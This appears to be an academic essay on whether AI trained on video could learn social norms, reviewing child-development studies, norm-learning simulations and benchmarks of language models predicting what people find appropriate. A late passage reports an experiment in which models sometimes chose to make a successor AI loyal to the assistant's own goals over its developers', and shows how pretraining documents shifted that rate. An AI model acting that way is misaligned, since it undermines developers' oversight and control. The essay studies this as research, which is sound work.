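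When several sets of norms explain the demonstrations equally well, researchers often prefer the simplest, for example the one with the fewest prohibitions. That may be sensible, but it amounts to choosing a starting probability for each set and adds no evidence from the footage. A model trained first on text gets its starting probabilities from that text.

### Whether an "ought" can come from an "is"

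An old objection to this approach, usually traced to David Hume, is that statements about what is the case don't by themselves imply anything about what ought to be. Footage only records what is the case, so it seems no amount of it could teach a learner what people ought to do.

The usual reply is that the learner only has to infer what people believe, not derive an "ought" from the film. Whether the customers in a cafeteria think it is wrong to leave a tray is a fact about them, and their frowns are evidence of it, just as wet umbrellas are evidence of rain. But the learner must already have the idea of a norm, because a learner that could consider only habits and desires would have to explain every frown as a personal dislike.

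I think of the objection as having more force against what developers do next.

An agent may follow whatever norms it infers from video, but nothing in the footage justifies doing so. Film of a lunch counter in the segregated American South might show white customers jeering at black students who sat down to order. A learner could correctly infer that those customers thought the students were wrong to sit there, but it would be a terrible mistake to conclude that they were. The students plainly didn't accept the norm, so a learner that assumes everyone in the room shares the same norms would also misdescribe the scene.

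Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, makes a similar complaint about systems that learn norms purely from data. One example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users. It called feminism a "cult" within hours and went offline the same day. Olson separates what a population thinks people should do from what the agent itself thinks they should do. A troll's message is useful evidence of the first, but the agent should disregard it when deciding the second.

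Olson accepts that an agent can learn conventions, such as wearing a suit to a meeting, only from other people. But Olson argues that an agent that relies on data for moral norms, such as not harming others, has the right view only if its data happened to be correct. Olson proposes testing a system by training it on correct judgements and then on the same judgements reversed. The reversal should change its views on conventions but not its views on harm.

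A learner that uses only Bayes' rule and footage would fail this test, because its conclusions about harm would also change with the new data. This is a serious fault in an agent that acts on those conclusions, but not in a system that only reports what a group believes, since its report should change if the group really has reversed its views. Olson wants developers to supply basic moral principles as guard rails, but concedes that these would also come from particular people. Someone has to decide which of a group's norms an agent should follow, because this can't be learned by watching the group for longer.

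### Learning rules by watching others comply

The cafeteria involved one possible norm, but a newcomer to a real community has to consider many at once. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) presents a learner for this situation and tests it in a Markov game, a simulated world where several agents act step by step and their combined actions determine what happens next.

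The agents in this world gather apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river becomes polluted. Three experienced agents followed five norms. For example, agents had to stay away from apples on someone else's territory, a cleaner had to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty, and a farmer had to give the cleaner apples in return. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps. It started with 68 possible rules and gave each a probability of 0.05. After each step, it calculated how likely the others' moves would be if they were following each rule, and updated the probabilities. No agent punished another, so the newcomer had to infer the norms entirely from what the others did.

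The newcomer learned most of the norms within those 300 steps, whereas earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions. It accepted a rule as a norm once the rule's probability reached 0.95. By the end, it had accepted 83% of the real norms, up from 25% a quarter of the way through. But the share of its accepted rules that were real had fallen from 47% to 32%. Watching for longer helped it find more of the real norms but also led it to accept more false ones.

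Some of the false rules were what Oldenburg and Tan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". For example, the newcomer concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, but the river rarely got that dirty because the cleaner kept cleaning it. Other false rules overlapped with real ones. Someone who cleans the river when it is 30% dirty also prevents it from reaching 40%. Because the newcomer judged each rule separately, it didn't notice that one rule already explained what it saw.

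It also missed a real norm, the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, and the newcomer's belief in the duty averaged only 0.4 after 300 steps. It couldn't tell a norm that people find hard to follow from one that doesn't exist. A person watching the farmer chase the cleaner with the apples would probably have guessed that the farmer owed payment.

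Oldenburg and Tan had to build a lot into the learner. It assumed that the others shared one set of norms, knew them with certainty and planned their actions sensibly around them. It could see everything that happened, and it had a complete list of the 68 possible rules. Video provides none of this, so a model has to work out from pixels who did what, often with people out of view, and without a list of rules to choose from.

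The learner's idea of a norm also left out part of what we need. For Oldenburg and Tan, believing in a norm means expecting all the agents to comply with a rule at least a certain proportion of the time, which is a descriptive norm by the definitions used here. The agents try to comply because Oldenburg and Tan penalised them for breaking any norm they believe in. In another experiment, three agents began without any norms, inferred some from one another's behaviour and eventually agreed on them. Some of these norms were pointless, such as not moving while facing east. All the agents might follow a rule like that, but none in these experiments could object when another agent broke it.

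The norms lasted longer when newcomers could see them followed more often. When Oldenburg and Tan replaced old agents with new ones, a prohibition on overpicking apples survived even if each agent lived for only 50 steps. Everyone followed it, so each newcomer had five others to learn from. For duties that applied to a single role, newcomers had at most one experienced agent to learn from, and the group sometimes forgot these duties even when agents lived for 600 steps.

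*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added sanctions and tested whether current language models could make such inferences. A newcomer enters a simulated café or shop with a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm, such as leaving only by the left door. The newcomer can always break the norm, but a red X immediately marks anyone who does. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm, then must complete new tasks without breaking it.

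The best model, Claude Opus 5, did this in 55.3% of the tests in a familiar layout. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 44.0%, but 90.7% when told the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the norm. People reached 88%, although that figure counts only the best performance on each norm.

The models' beliefs about the norm improved most after the models broke it themselves and received a sanction, less after they saw another agent do so, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep their distance from members of other groups. It watched others break this supposed norm 173 times without a sanction, but kept believing it until it received a sanction itself for something else. Every breach in this world draws an immediate sanction, so the first of those 173 moves should have refuted the belief. A model trained only on video would have no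 sanctions of its own to correct such a mistake.

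## What children learn about norms by watching

The language models in NormGym learned most about a norm by breaking it and being sanctioned. Three-year-olds can learn one by watching a stranger handle a few odd objects once. They may conclude that it has to be done that way and protest when somebody does it differently. This is some of the best evidence that a learner can pick up norms by watching, but by that age children have also spent years listening to people and being told off by them.

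### An adult who seems to know what to do

In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) tested 64 three-year-olds in German daycare centres. Each child watched an adult do something new with unfamiliar objects. In one task, the adult put a small block on a polystyrene board and pushed it along with a suction cup until it fell into a gutter at the end. The child then had a turn. Then a hand puppet called Max, who had been asleep during the adult's turn, put the block on the board and tilted it so that the block slid into the gutter. Max got the block to the same place, so the children had no practical reason to object.

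Nobody named the activity or told the children that there was a right way to do it. The adult's manner varied. With half of the children, he took the objects from his own box and seemed to know exactly what they were for, raising a finger and humming. With the other half, he looked puzzled, touched his chin and shrugged, as if he was making it up. He performed the same action in both cases. Schmidt and colleagues also varied whether the adult seemed to be teaching. He either sat with the child, used the child's name and made eye contact, or sat at a separate table as a stranger and never looked at anyone.

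Children protested at Max's version in an average of 2.47 of the four tasks when the adult had seemed to know the action, and in 1.13 when he had seemed to improvise. Teaching made little difference. Of the 16 children who had only watched the confident stranger at the other table, 14 protested at least once, compared with 15 of the 16 he had addressed directly.

This result counts against natural pedagogy, the theory that children treat an action as generally valid because someone has shown it to them with eye contact and similar signals. Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) suggest that children might still rely more heavily on a conclusion if someone has deliberately taught it to them. Even so, the result is encouraging for video pretraining, because most people in ordinary footage aren't teaching the viewer anything.

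Children copied the confident adult more often, but his manner mattered even among those who had copied him in full. They protested in 70% of tasks if he had seemed confident and in 42% if he had seemed to improvise. This suggests that they didn't protest only because they wanted Max to do what they had just done themselves. When children hadn't copied the adult at all, they protested in only one of 20 tasks. Perhaps they hadn't been paying attention, or perhaps taking a turn, which a model trained only on video can't do, helps a child see an action as having a right way to do it.

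The experiment also included speech. The confident stranger muttered "I'll do that now, yes", while the puzzled one said "Huh, what's that?" These remarks reveal whether the speaker knows the objects, but they aren't moral commentary because they don't state a rule or judge anyone. With the sound off, a viewer would still see the raised finger and the shrug but would miss the remarks and the humming. The experiment can't show which of these cues the children used.

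The children had also learned in warm-up games that they could correct Max. He tried to draw with the wrong end of a pencil, and if a child said nothing, he asked how it worked. This may have increased protest in every group, but it doesn't explain why the confident adult's action led to more protest.

### A rule about a snail shell

Even after watching the puzzled adult, children protested in about a quarter of the tasks. Schmidt and colleagues wondered whether young children assume there is a norm unless something suggests otherwise. Schmidt, Butler, Heinz and Tomasello pursued this idea in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016). As Schmidt and Rakoczy describe the experiment, a stranger took some junk out of a rubbish bag and did something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell forward a little with a piece of wood. Three-year-olds who happened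 to see this copied it and protested when someone else later used the junk differently, but not if the stranger had made the action look accidental.

The children inferred from one action what other people should do, and they distinguished a deliberate act from an accident that might have moved the shell in much the same way. But their conclusion was wrong, because there is no norm about how to push snail shells. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology titled its summary of the work *Children overeagerly seeking social rules*.

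In terms of the cafeteria calculation, these children began with such a high probability of a norm that a single observation was enough to convince them. A learner like this finds real norms quickly but also accepts many false ones. If a child sees 100 deliberate acts in a day, 30 of which follow a norm, and takes all 100 to be rules, the child will learn all 30 norms but also 70 false rules. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer ended up with a similar proportion of false rules after watching the apple gatherers.

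This tendency may serve a small child well. Pushing a snail shell in one particular way does no harm, whereas a child who misses a rule about other people's belongings will get into trouble. Schmidt and Rakoczy suggest that the tendency helps children pick up the many practices in their culture. It would be less useful in a household robot, which might mistake the way one person stirs tea for a rule and correct guests who stir it differently.

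Children also infer what members of a group should do from what most of them do. If most members of an invented group called Hibbles wear red, children conclude that a new Hibble should too. A child who reasoned this way in the littered garage in Cialdini and colleagues' study might decide that people ought to drop their handbills on the floor.

The same tendency may explain overimitation, in which children copy parts of an action that serve no purpose. According to Schmidt and Rakoczy, recent evidence suggests that children copy these steps because they think the steps belong to the proper way of doing things, not because they think the steps work. Children leave the steps out when the aim is efficiency, and they protest when someone else skips them in an activity that seems to have a set form.

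### Whether a protest shows an understanding of norms

Psychologists disagree about what these protests mean. To explain the 2011 results, Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015) argue in *Young children's protest* that a child may object because Max is defying an adult, or may be trying to help a puppet who doesn't know what to do.

Comparing the confident adult with the puzzled one doesn't rule out either explanation. A puzzled adult has less authority to defy, and also gives a child less reason to think Max is making a mistake. Schmidt and colleagues counted saying "It does not go like this!" as protest, but they also counted handing Max the suction cup, which could easily be an attempt to help.

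Heyes (2023) is more sceptical in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*. On Heyes's account, the children may have expected Max to act as the adult had, and been surprised when he didn't. They may also have learned that forceful words such as "no" and "must" get people to change what they are doing. The children could then protest without thinking about norms as such, an ability that would develop later through years of dealing with other people.

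Some other results are hard to explain by surprise alone. In one experiment that Schmidt and Rakoczy review, three-year-olds enforced a new game rule if everyone involved had agreed to it. If anyone had dissented, they let later deviations pass, even when 90% of the group had agreed. A child who was merely surprised by unusual moves should still have been surprised when nearly everyone had accepted the rule. But the players in that experiment talked about the rule, so it is better evidence that three-year-olds understand norms than that they can learn them by watching.

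If Heyes is right, a machine could produce the same protest fairly easily. A video model that had seen the adult push the block would make a larger prediction error when Max tilted the board, and a language model attached to it could generate the words "It doesn't go like this". The machine's protest would be no better evidence of a norm than the child's.

### Seeing how others react

In the block and snail shell experiments, nobody reacted to the adult's action, but reactions are what should best distinguish a norm from a habit in footage. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* (Turner, Nielsen and Collier-Baker, 2014) tested whether children use them.

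Researchers showed 44 three-year-olds films of five adults getting a toy out of a box. The first four adults used a slow method with unnecessary steps, and the fifth used a much quicker one. In one version, the four then smiled, nodded and gave the fifth adult a thumbs-up. In another, they frowned, shook their heads and made "tsk, tsk" noises, and in a third they didn't react. A fourth group of children also saw no reaction, but saw each method the same number of times. Each child then tried the box, and repeated this with two other devices.

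| What the group did after the fifth adult's turn | Average first attempts that copied the majority (out of 3) | Approximate total (out of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 2.91 | 32 |
| Disapproved | 2.81 | 31 |
| Didn't react | 2.45 | 27 |
| Didn't react, and each method appeared three times | 2.18 | 24 |

The children copied the majority whatever the reaction was. The results for approval and disapproval differed by only about one attempt in 33. Turner and colleagues conclude that what a group does matters more to young children than how it reacts, at least when the children are watching other people interact.

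The children may still have noticed and understood the reactions. A thumbs-up marks the quick method as acceptable without making the slow one wrong, so a child who understood it could still copy the four adults. Disapproval had little room to make a difference, because children copied the majority in about 27 of 33 attempts without it. With only 11 children in each group, the experiment could also have detected only a large effect. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they measured what the children did, not what they thought of each method. They add that a reaction from a parent, or one directed at the child, might have had more influence.

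One of the adults in the film also reacted aloud, saying "Yes, that's a great way to do it!" or "No, that's not how you do it!" Even this very simple moral commentary didn't noticeably change what these children copied.

Younger children do respond to anger in some circumstances. Turner and colleagues describe an experiment by Repacholi and Meltzoff in which an adult pulled a toy dumbbell apart and another adult either became angry or stayed neutral. Eighteen-month-olds copied the action less after seeing the anger, but only if the angry adult could see what they were doing. Perhaps they had learned only that this person would be angry with them, because a child who thought that pulling the toy apart was wrong would have less reason to care who was looking.

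The psychologist Albert Bandura found a similar difference between learning and behaviour in an experiment published in 1965. He showed 66 nursery-school children a film of a man attacking an inflatable doll in unusual ways. In one ending, another adult praised the man and gave him sweets and drinks. In another, the adult called him a bully and spanked him, and in a third, nothing happened to him. When left with a similar doll, the children who had seen the punishment copied fewer attacks than the others did. Bandura then offered juice and stickers for each attack the children could reproduce, and the difference disappeared. The groups had learned the attacks equally well, and the punishment had affected only whether the children used them.

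The children who saw no consequences copied about as many attacks as those who saw the man rewarded, which fits Wilson's point that a lack of punishment can act as a tacit reward. An agent trained on video could likewise learn an act from a film that condemns it, and even if it behaved well at first, it might perform the act once doing so brought a reward.

### What infants expect

Even infants may connect acting differently from others with disapproval. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, showed 11-month-olds cartoons in which two characters did the same thing, such as knocking two balls together. A third character then did either the same thing or something else, such as throwing the balls in the air. The first two either looked happy and moved closer or looked angry and turned away. They made sounds like "hey" and "arg" but never spoke.

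Köster and Hepach measured the infants' pupils, which tend to widen when an infant is surprised. The pupils widened more when the pair rejected a character who had acted like them, or welcomed one who hadn't. Neither an angry face nor a new action had this effect by itself, so the infants seem to have reacted to the combination. This resembles the second kind of knowledge a viewer at the bus stop might acquire, that people disapprove of a breach.

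The evidence is fairly thin, however. It comes from 29 infants, after the researchers excluded 15 others for lack of usable eye-tracking data. The infants didn't look longer at the unexpected endings, although Köster and Hepach had predicted they would. The infants may also have expected characters who act alike to like each other, which needn't involve any rule. And Schmidt and Rakoczy object that looking times can't distinguish "she will" from "she ought to", an objection that applies to pupil size too.

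### A tour of a strange neighbourhood

Older children can draw broader conclusions from what they see. In *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (Schroeder, Darling and Blake, 2025), 99 children aged nine to eleven watched an online slideshow of "Neighborhood X". Half saw people behaving well in 11 situations, such as a girl waiting her turn for a slide or a man cleaning up after his dog. The others saw the same people behaving badly in the same places.

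Schroeder and colleagues then asked how many people in the neighbourhood would do various things, including three that hadn't appeared in the slideshow. One was keeping a package meant for another household. Children who had seen the bad behaviour expected many more people to do this too. They had generalized from the acts in the pictures to how people there behave.

The children also adjusted how much they shared. Each child could split 13 quarters with an unnamed child from Neighborhood X. The median gift was five quarters among those who had seen bad behaviour and six among the others. The slideshow did not affect how much the children helped when the researchers later asked for help with a dull task, or whether they thought things like littering were acceptable.

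So these children kept the descriptive norm of a place separate from their own judgement, as Olson wants a machine to do. The slideshow is unlikely to have taught them this, because a ten-year-old has already heard a great deal about littering. A model that had learned about conduct only from Neighborhood X would have had no earlier views to keep.

The study doesn't show whether children can infer an injunctive norm from pictures, because Schroeder and colleagues asked what the neighbours would do and what the children themselves thought acceptable, but not what the neighbours thought acceptable. The pictures also had captions, and the wording of one, "We saw this girl cut in line for the slide", already marks the act as a breach. The smaller gifts may also have other explanations, such as a wish to punish someone from an unpleasant neighbourhood. Nearly all the children were white and most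 came from well-off families, so children elsewhere might react differently.

Videos without captions can also make children more generous. Schroeder and colleagues cite experiments in which four- to eight-year-olds shared more after watching a video of two or three people sharing generously. Watching one person share generously several times didn't have this effect. The children seem to have treated agreement between people as better evidence of a norm than repetition by one person, as the visitor to the cafeteria should.

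Spoken words in a video also affect children, at least older ones. In another study that Schroeder and colleagues cite, children in six societies watched a video of a local adult who called a generous choice right and a selfish one wrong. Afterwards they chose the generous option more often than children who had heard that both were fine. The effect appeared between the ages of six and eight and grew stronger through childhood. Age may partly explain why a spoken "No, that's not how you do it!" had so little effect on Turner and colleagues' three-year-olds, although copying a way of opening a box is also very different from giving something up.

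### What a video model may lack

The children in these experiments saw very little, so much of what they concluded must have come from expectations they already had, above all that there would be norms. Evidence from chimpanzees suggests that years of watching a group may not be enough to produce this expectation. Schmidt and Rakoczy describe a female chimpanzee who moved to a new group and adopted its way of cracking nuts, but she may have been following her own interests instead of a norm. In an experiment, chimpanzees punished a thief who took their own food but did nothing when they saw a thief take another chimpanzee's food.

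Researchers still disagree about whether this expectation is inborn. Heyes thinks infants start with general ways of learning that many animals share, and children then develop a specifically human way of thinking about norms by interacting with others. If the expectation is inborn, developers may have to build something similar into a model. If Heyes is right, a model might acquire it through experience, but probably not by watching without taking part.

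Children also pay attention to what people intend. Three-year-olds saw no norm in an action that looked accidental, and in moral cases they don't blame someone who had no choice. But they still protest when someone breaks a convention, such as the rules of a sorting task, for reasons outside that person's control. A video model also has some reason to learn about intention, because telling accidents from deliberate acts helps it predict what happens next. Someone who knocks over a cup by accident, for example, will usually pick it up. But the model could rely on rough signs of an accident, such as a startled face, and mistake a calm person's accidental spill for a deliberate one.

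A child also has a reason to care what the group thinks. Three-year-olds criticise members of their own group more than outsiders for breaking the rules of a game, but they object equally to harm caused by either. *The emergence of human prosociality* argues that children who enforce an arbitrary rule when the breach doesn't affect them care about the group's way of doing things for its own sake. A model trained to predict video isn't a member of any group in the videos. It may learn their norms, but prediction gives it no reason to follow them.

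Knowing a norm doesn't guarantee that children follow it. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* cites an experiment in which six- to nine-year-olds in Germany were more likely to share when told to share as they thought they should than when told to share as they wished.

Finally, other people correct children's mistakes. A child who insists that everyone must push snail shells with a piece of wood will soon meet someone who says that it doesn't matter. According to *The Roles of Shame and Guilt in the Development of Aggression*, children learn social rules by observing how others evaluate both the child's own behaviour and the behaviour of people around them. Video provides only the second kind of evidence, so a model that assumed norms as readily as a three-year-old might never unlearn the false ones.

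### Children with little access to conversation

All the hearing children in these experiments grew up surrounded by moral commentary. To find out how much it helped them, we would need to study children who see everyday life but can follow little of what people say about it. Many deaf children are in roughly this position. *Considering parental hearing status as a social determinant of deaf population health* reports that more than 90% of deaf children are born into hearing families, and that fewer than 8% regularly take part in fluent conversations in a sign language.

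Deaf adults often describe family meals where they couldn't understand the conversation around them, an experience known as dinner table syndrome. *Education and health of children with hearing loss* describes a survey of 211 deaf Americans in which those with hearing parents were 17.6 times as likely to report this experience. Neither hearing aids nor cochlear implants, which turn sound into electrical signals to the hearing nerve, made a difference to the result. A child at such a table can see who frowns at whom but may never learn why.

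*Preliminary findings on associations between moral emotions and social behavior* compared young children who had cochlear implants with hearing children. Those with implants showed lower levels of moral emotions, a term that usually covers feelings such as guilt and shame, but their social functioning was just as good. If children needed to hear moral commentary to behave well, we might expect the children with implants to have serious trouble with norms. The results may mean that children can learn how to behave largely by watching, while conversation teaches them to feel responsible when they break a norm.

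But parents may have influenced both results. The study suggests that parents of children with implants may be more lenient, and so rate the same behaviour more favourably. Lenient parents may also correct their children less often, in which case the children would be missing correction as well as conversation. Children with implants also hear some speech, so the results can't show how a child would develop without any. A lack of conversation can harm children in other ways, too. Deaf adults commonly describe it as a childhood trauma, which could affect a child's emotions regardless of what the child had learned about norms.

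Deaf children also do much more than watch, because people respond to what they do. A parent who shares no language with a child can still take a toy away, point angrily at a mess or smile when the child shares. If such a child learns not to grab, this shows that someone can learn the norm without hearing or reading the rule, but it doesn't show that watching alone would have been enough. A model trained on silent video gets no language and no response to its own behavior.

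A more useful study would compare deaf children whose parents sign fluently with deaf children who have little access to any language. Researchers could use pictures to ask both groups about queues and other everyday norms. If both groups recognised pushing in as wrong, but only the signing children excused someone who pushed in to replace a dropped spoon, that would suggest that people can learn a rule largely from conduct and correction but need conversation to learn its exceptions.

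## What models trained on text know about social norms

A language model learns from an enormous amount of writing but never from watching people act. A deaf child at a hearing family's dinner table is in roughly the opposite position, seeing what people do but missing much of what they say about it. The model's accuracy in predicting what people approve of sets a standard for agents trained on video. An agent that predicts less accurately has little to offer as a source of norms, unless it gets right some of what the language model gets wrong.

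### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) uses ratings of 555 everyday scenarios. Each scenario, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus, combines one of 37 behaviours with one of 15 situations. A sample of 555 people from the United States provided the ratings, each scoring 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The average rating is a fairly direct measure of the injunctive norm.

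Strimling and colleagues then asked four language models to estimate the average for every scenario.

| Model | Average error (points) | Participants whose own ratings were further from the average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

The models could answer in decimals, while people had to choose whole numbers, but rounding the models' estimates made little difference. GPT-4.5 still came closer than 553 of the 555 participants, and Claude Sonnet 4 came closer than 96% of them.

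A more serious problem is that the models estimated the average rating, while the people gave their own. Suppose half the participants give singing in the park a 5 and the other half give it a 9, so the average is 7. They may all know that opinion is divided, but each of them is 2 points from the average, so a model that answers 7 scores better than every participant without knowing anything they don't.

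Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness mostly report a shared norm, not a personal preference. This is probably truer of fighting in church than of singing in the park. They also suggest asking people to guess the average rating, which would make the comparison fair. Without that test, the results show that the models predict American opinion accurately, but not that they identify American norms better than Americans do.

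The size of a video-trained agent's error is therefore a better target than the share of people it beats. To match these models, the agent would have to come within about 0.7 to 0.9 points of the average on the same scenarios. It should also beat simple guesses that ignore the situation. Fighting is presumably inappropriate almost anywhere, and drinking water rarely bothers anyone, so an agent could score fairly well just by knowing which acts people generally dislike.

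Strimling and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they credit the models' accuracy to learning from language alone. Google also trained Gemini 2.5 Pro on images, audio and video, and all three companies used human feedback to adjust their models after pretraining. Text is the most likely source of most of this knowledge, but a clean comparison with video would need a model trained only on text.

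### Where the predictions go wrong

Video might add information where the models' errors are largest. The table lists some of the scenarios on which GPT-4.5 did worst, along with the later models' estimates.

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | 3.02 | 8.85 | 7.85 | 8.42 |
| Read in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
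| Read in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
| Run at a football game | 4.55 | 7.77 | 5.69 | 7.85 | 6.52 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that participants interpreted reading in church as reading hymns or scripture with everyone else, while most of the models interpreted it as reading one's own book during the service. Mumbling may be the most considerate way to talk in a cinema, even though it sounds rude in general.

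Some of these errors could occur because people rarely write about ordinary conduct. Few people report that a congregation read the words of a hymn, for example, so a model might learn about reading in church mainly from cases where it was out of place.

This is only a conjecture, and the table gives some reasons to doubt it. The error about waving almost disappears in the later models, although people presumably hadn't begun to write more about waving in bedrooms. GPT-5 made the opposite mistake about reading in church. Kissing at the movies is also a common subject. Strimling and colleagues suspect that books and films often show it but leave out the annoyed people sitting nearby, so that error may come from what writers choose to say.

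We also shouldn't read too much into the later models' improvement on this list, because it contains the scenarios GPT-4.5 did worst on, and almost any other model would look better on those. Across all 555 scenarios, the four models tended to err in the same direction, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. A better test of the conjecture would count how often each scenario appears in a large sample of web text, then check whether the models make larger errors on the rarer ones.

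Video could correct some of these errors more easily than others. Film of a church service would show a whole congregation reading together and nobody objecting. A cinema is usually too dark for a camera to record the faces of people sitting behind a kissing couple. Running at a football game is hard to judge from video because people rated it near the middle of the scale. They may not dislike it enough to frown, so a viewer could easily conclude that they don't mind at all.

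### Norms in ninety societies

The United States is probably one of the easiest countries for these models because so much of their training text is American. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested GPT-5 and three newer models on 90 societies. More than 25,000 people had rated 150 scenarios in a survey, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park, and the models estimated each society's average rating for each scenario.

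The models made societies look much too similar. Their estimates varied across societies only 43% to 49% as much as the survey averages did, depending on the model. Within a single society, the models exaggerated the differences between scenarios, so avoidance of extreme numbers doesn't explain the similarity.

The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter. When Eriksson and colleagues compared the estimates with the survey across societies for each scenario, the average correlation was between 0.23 and 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. Within a society, the correlation across scenarios was 0.83 to 0.87. So a model can usually predict whether people in Turkey find eating or arguing at a party more acceptable, but it is much worse at predicting whether Turks or Brazilians mind the arguing more.

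Eriksson and colleagues also compared the models with individual respondents. Averaged across societies, the models came closer to the survey averages than 46% to 82% of respondents did, depending on the model. In each model's worst society, it came closer than only 2% to 17% of respondents. As in the American comparison, respondents gave their own opinions rather than estimating the average, so the models did badly in some societies despite having an advantage.

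Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. For GPT-5, the average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models were generally more accurate on behaviour that survey respondents considered vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences over vulgarity, which would fit the idea that text is misleading about ordinary conduct.

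But bargaining is a counterexample. Travel guides often explain where visitors should haggle, yet GPT-5's correlation for bargaining was only 0.12. The results for kissing may have another explanation. A model that knows roughly how religious or conservative each country is could guess where people object to kissing in public, even if it had learned nothing about kissing there. It may have no similar way to guess for newspapers. With only 15 behaviours in the survey, we can't choose between these explanations.

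Asking in the local language helped a little, but none of the models reproduced the differences between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. The models were also poor at predicting how norms had changed over 20 years. They got the direction of change right for 46% to 65% of scenarios, depending on the model, while always guessing "more permissive" would have been right for 56%.

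The survey's samples weren't nationally representative, and about 70% of the respondents in a typical society were students. However, students' averages were almost identical to the full samples' averages, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely improved its accuracy.

Video is therefore a promising source for learning how everyday conduct differs between cultures. Film from Algiers and Riyadh could show how people talk on buses in each city, which residents may not have written down. But to learn what people there find appropriate, a developer would still need enough footage from both cities of people breaking norms and others reacting.

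### Which text the knowledge comes from

Online text contains both moral commentary and plain descriptions of what people did. If the descriptions are enough to teach a model norms, silent video might be enough too, because it contains much of the same information. But silent video leaves out the commentary, so it would not be enough if models depend on that.

Models trained on text seem to get their knowledge of social norms mostly from pretraining. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that pretrained models already represent moral distinctions internally, and that later training alters these distinctions but doesn't create them. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, obtained moral judgements from pretrained models without human labels by searching for answers that fit together well. Models fine-tuned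 on these answers did at least as well as models fine-tuned on people's answers. Neither result shows which kind of pretraining text mattered.

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, searched the public training data of the language model OLMo-2 for phrases from its moral explanations. For explanations in English, only about 3% of the wording matched the training text exactly, so the model evidently wasn't just copying out moral advice. More than 90% of the documents that matched these explanations came from a general web crawl. But the crawl is by far the largest part of the training data and includes everything from sermons to recipes, so this result does little to show what kind of document taught the norms.

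Farid and colleagues also warn that a matching document may not have influenced the answer. A phrase like "unfair to everyone else" could appear in thousands of documents even if the model learned about queues from a story that doesn't contain it. Other methods estimate a document's influence more directly, but *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) cautions that relying on one type may give an incomplete picture. Brazilek and Dunn (2026) tried one such method in *Assert, don't describe*, and the effects that appeared largest changed direction between versions of their data.

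Changing the training data and observing the result is a better way to establish causes. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several language models from scratch on different versions of the same data. They asked each model to choose, as an AI assistant, between a good and a bad action. One choice was whether to make a successor model loyal to its developers' goals or to the assistant's own.

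A model trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. Removing most of the text about AI reduced this to 31%. Adding artificial documents about AI systems that behave badly raised it to 51%, while adding documents about systems that behave well cut it to 9%. The documents about good behaviour also reduced the rate from 40% to 6% on a separate set of questions for which Tice and colleagues had generated no documents.

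So adding documents to pretraining text can change what a model chooses, even when they make up only about 1% of the text. But Tice and colleagues' documents described what an AI did and explained why it rejected the alternative, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the described conduct from the effect of the reasons. Filtering out text about AI doesn't separate them either, because it removes stories, news and moral arguments together. The experiment also concerned how AI systems behave, not the norms that people expect one another to follow. The models may have learned something like a descriptive norm for AI assistants and followed it.

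Brazilek and Dunn came closer to separating judgement from description, though only for animal welfare. They created pairs of short passages that differed in one feature. For example, one passage called rescuing trapped animals from ventilation shafts a "moral duty", and its counterpart called it a "protocol". For each feature, they fine-tuned two small language models on either 100 passages with it or 100 without it, then measured how strongly the models preferred answers that favoured animal welfare.

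Moral vocabulary strengthened this preference in both models. Concrete sensory detail, such as the sound of claws scraping on metal, weakened it compared with more abstract description. Brazilek and Dunn conclude that a model learns a position from text that asserts it, and that describing a scene teaches the model only about that scene.

Some of their other results fit this conclusion less well. Passages about an animal bleeding from deep cuts also strengthened the preference, compared with passages about an animal resting unharmed, and the example they give contains no moral vocabulary. In the larger model, these injury passages had a bigger effect than moral vocabulary did. Telling events as a story also strengthened the preference. Silent video can show an injury and the order of events, so it could contain some of what worked in these passages.

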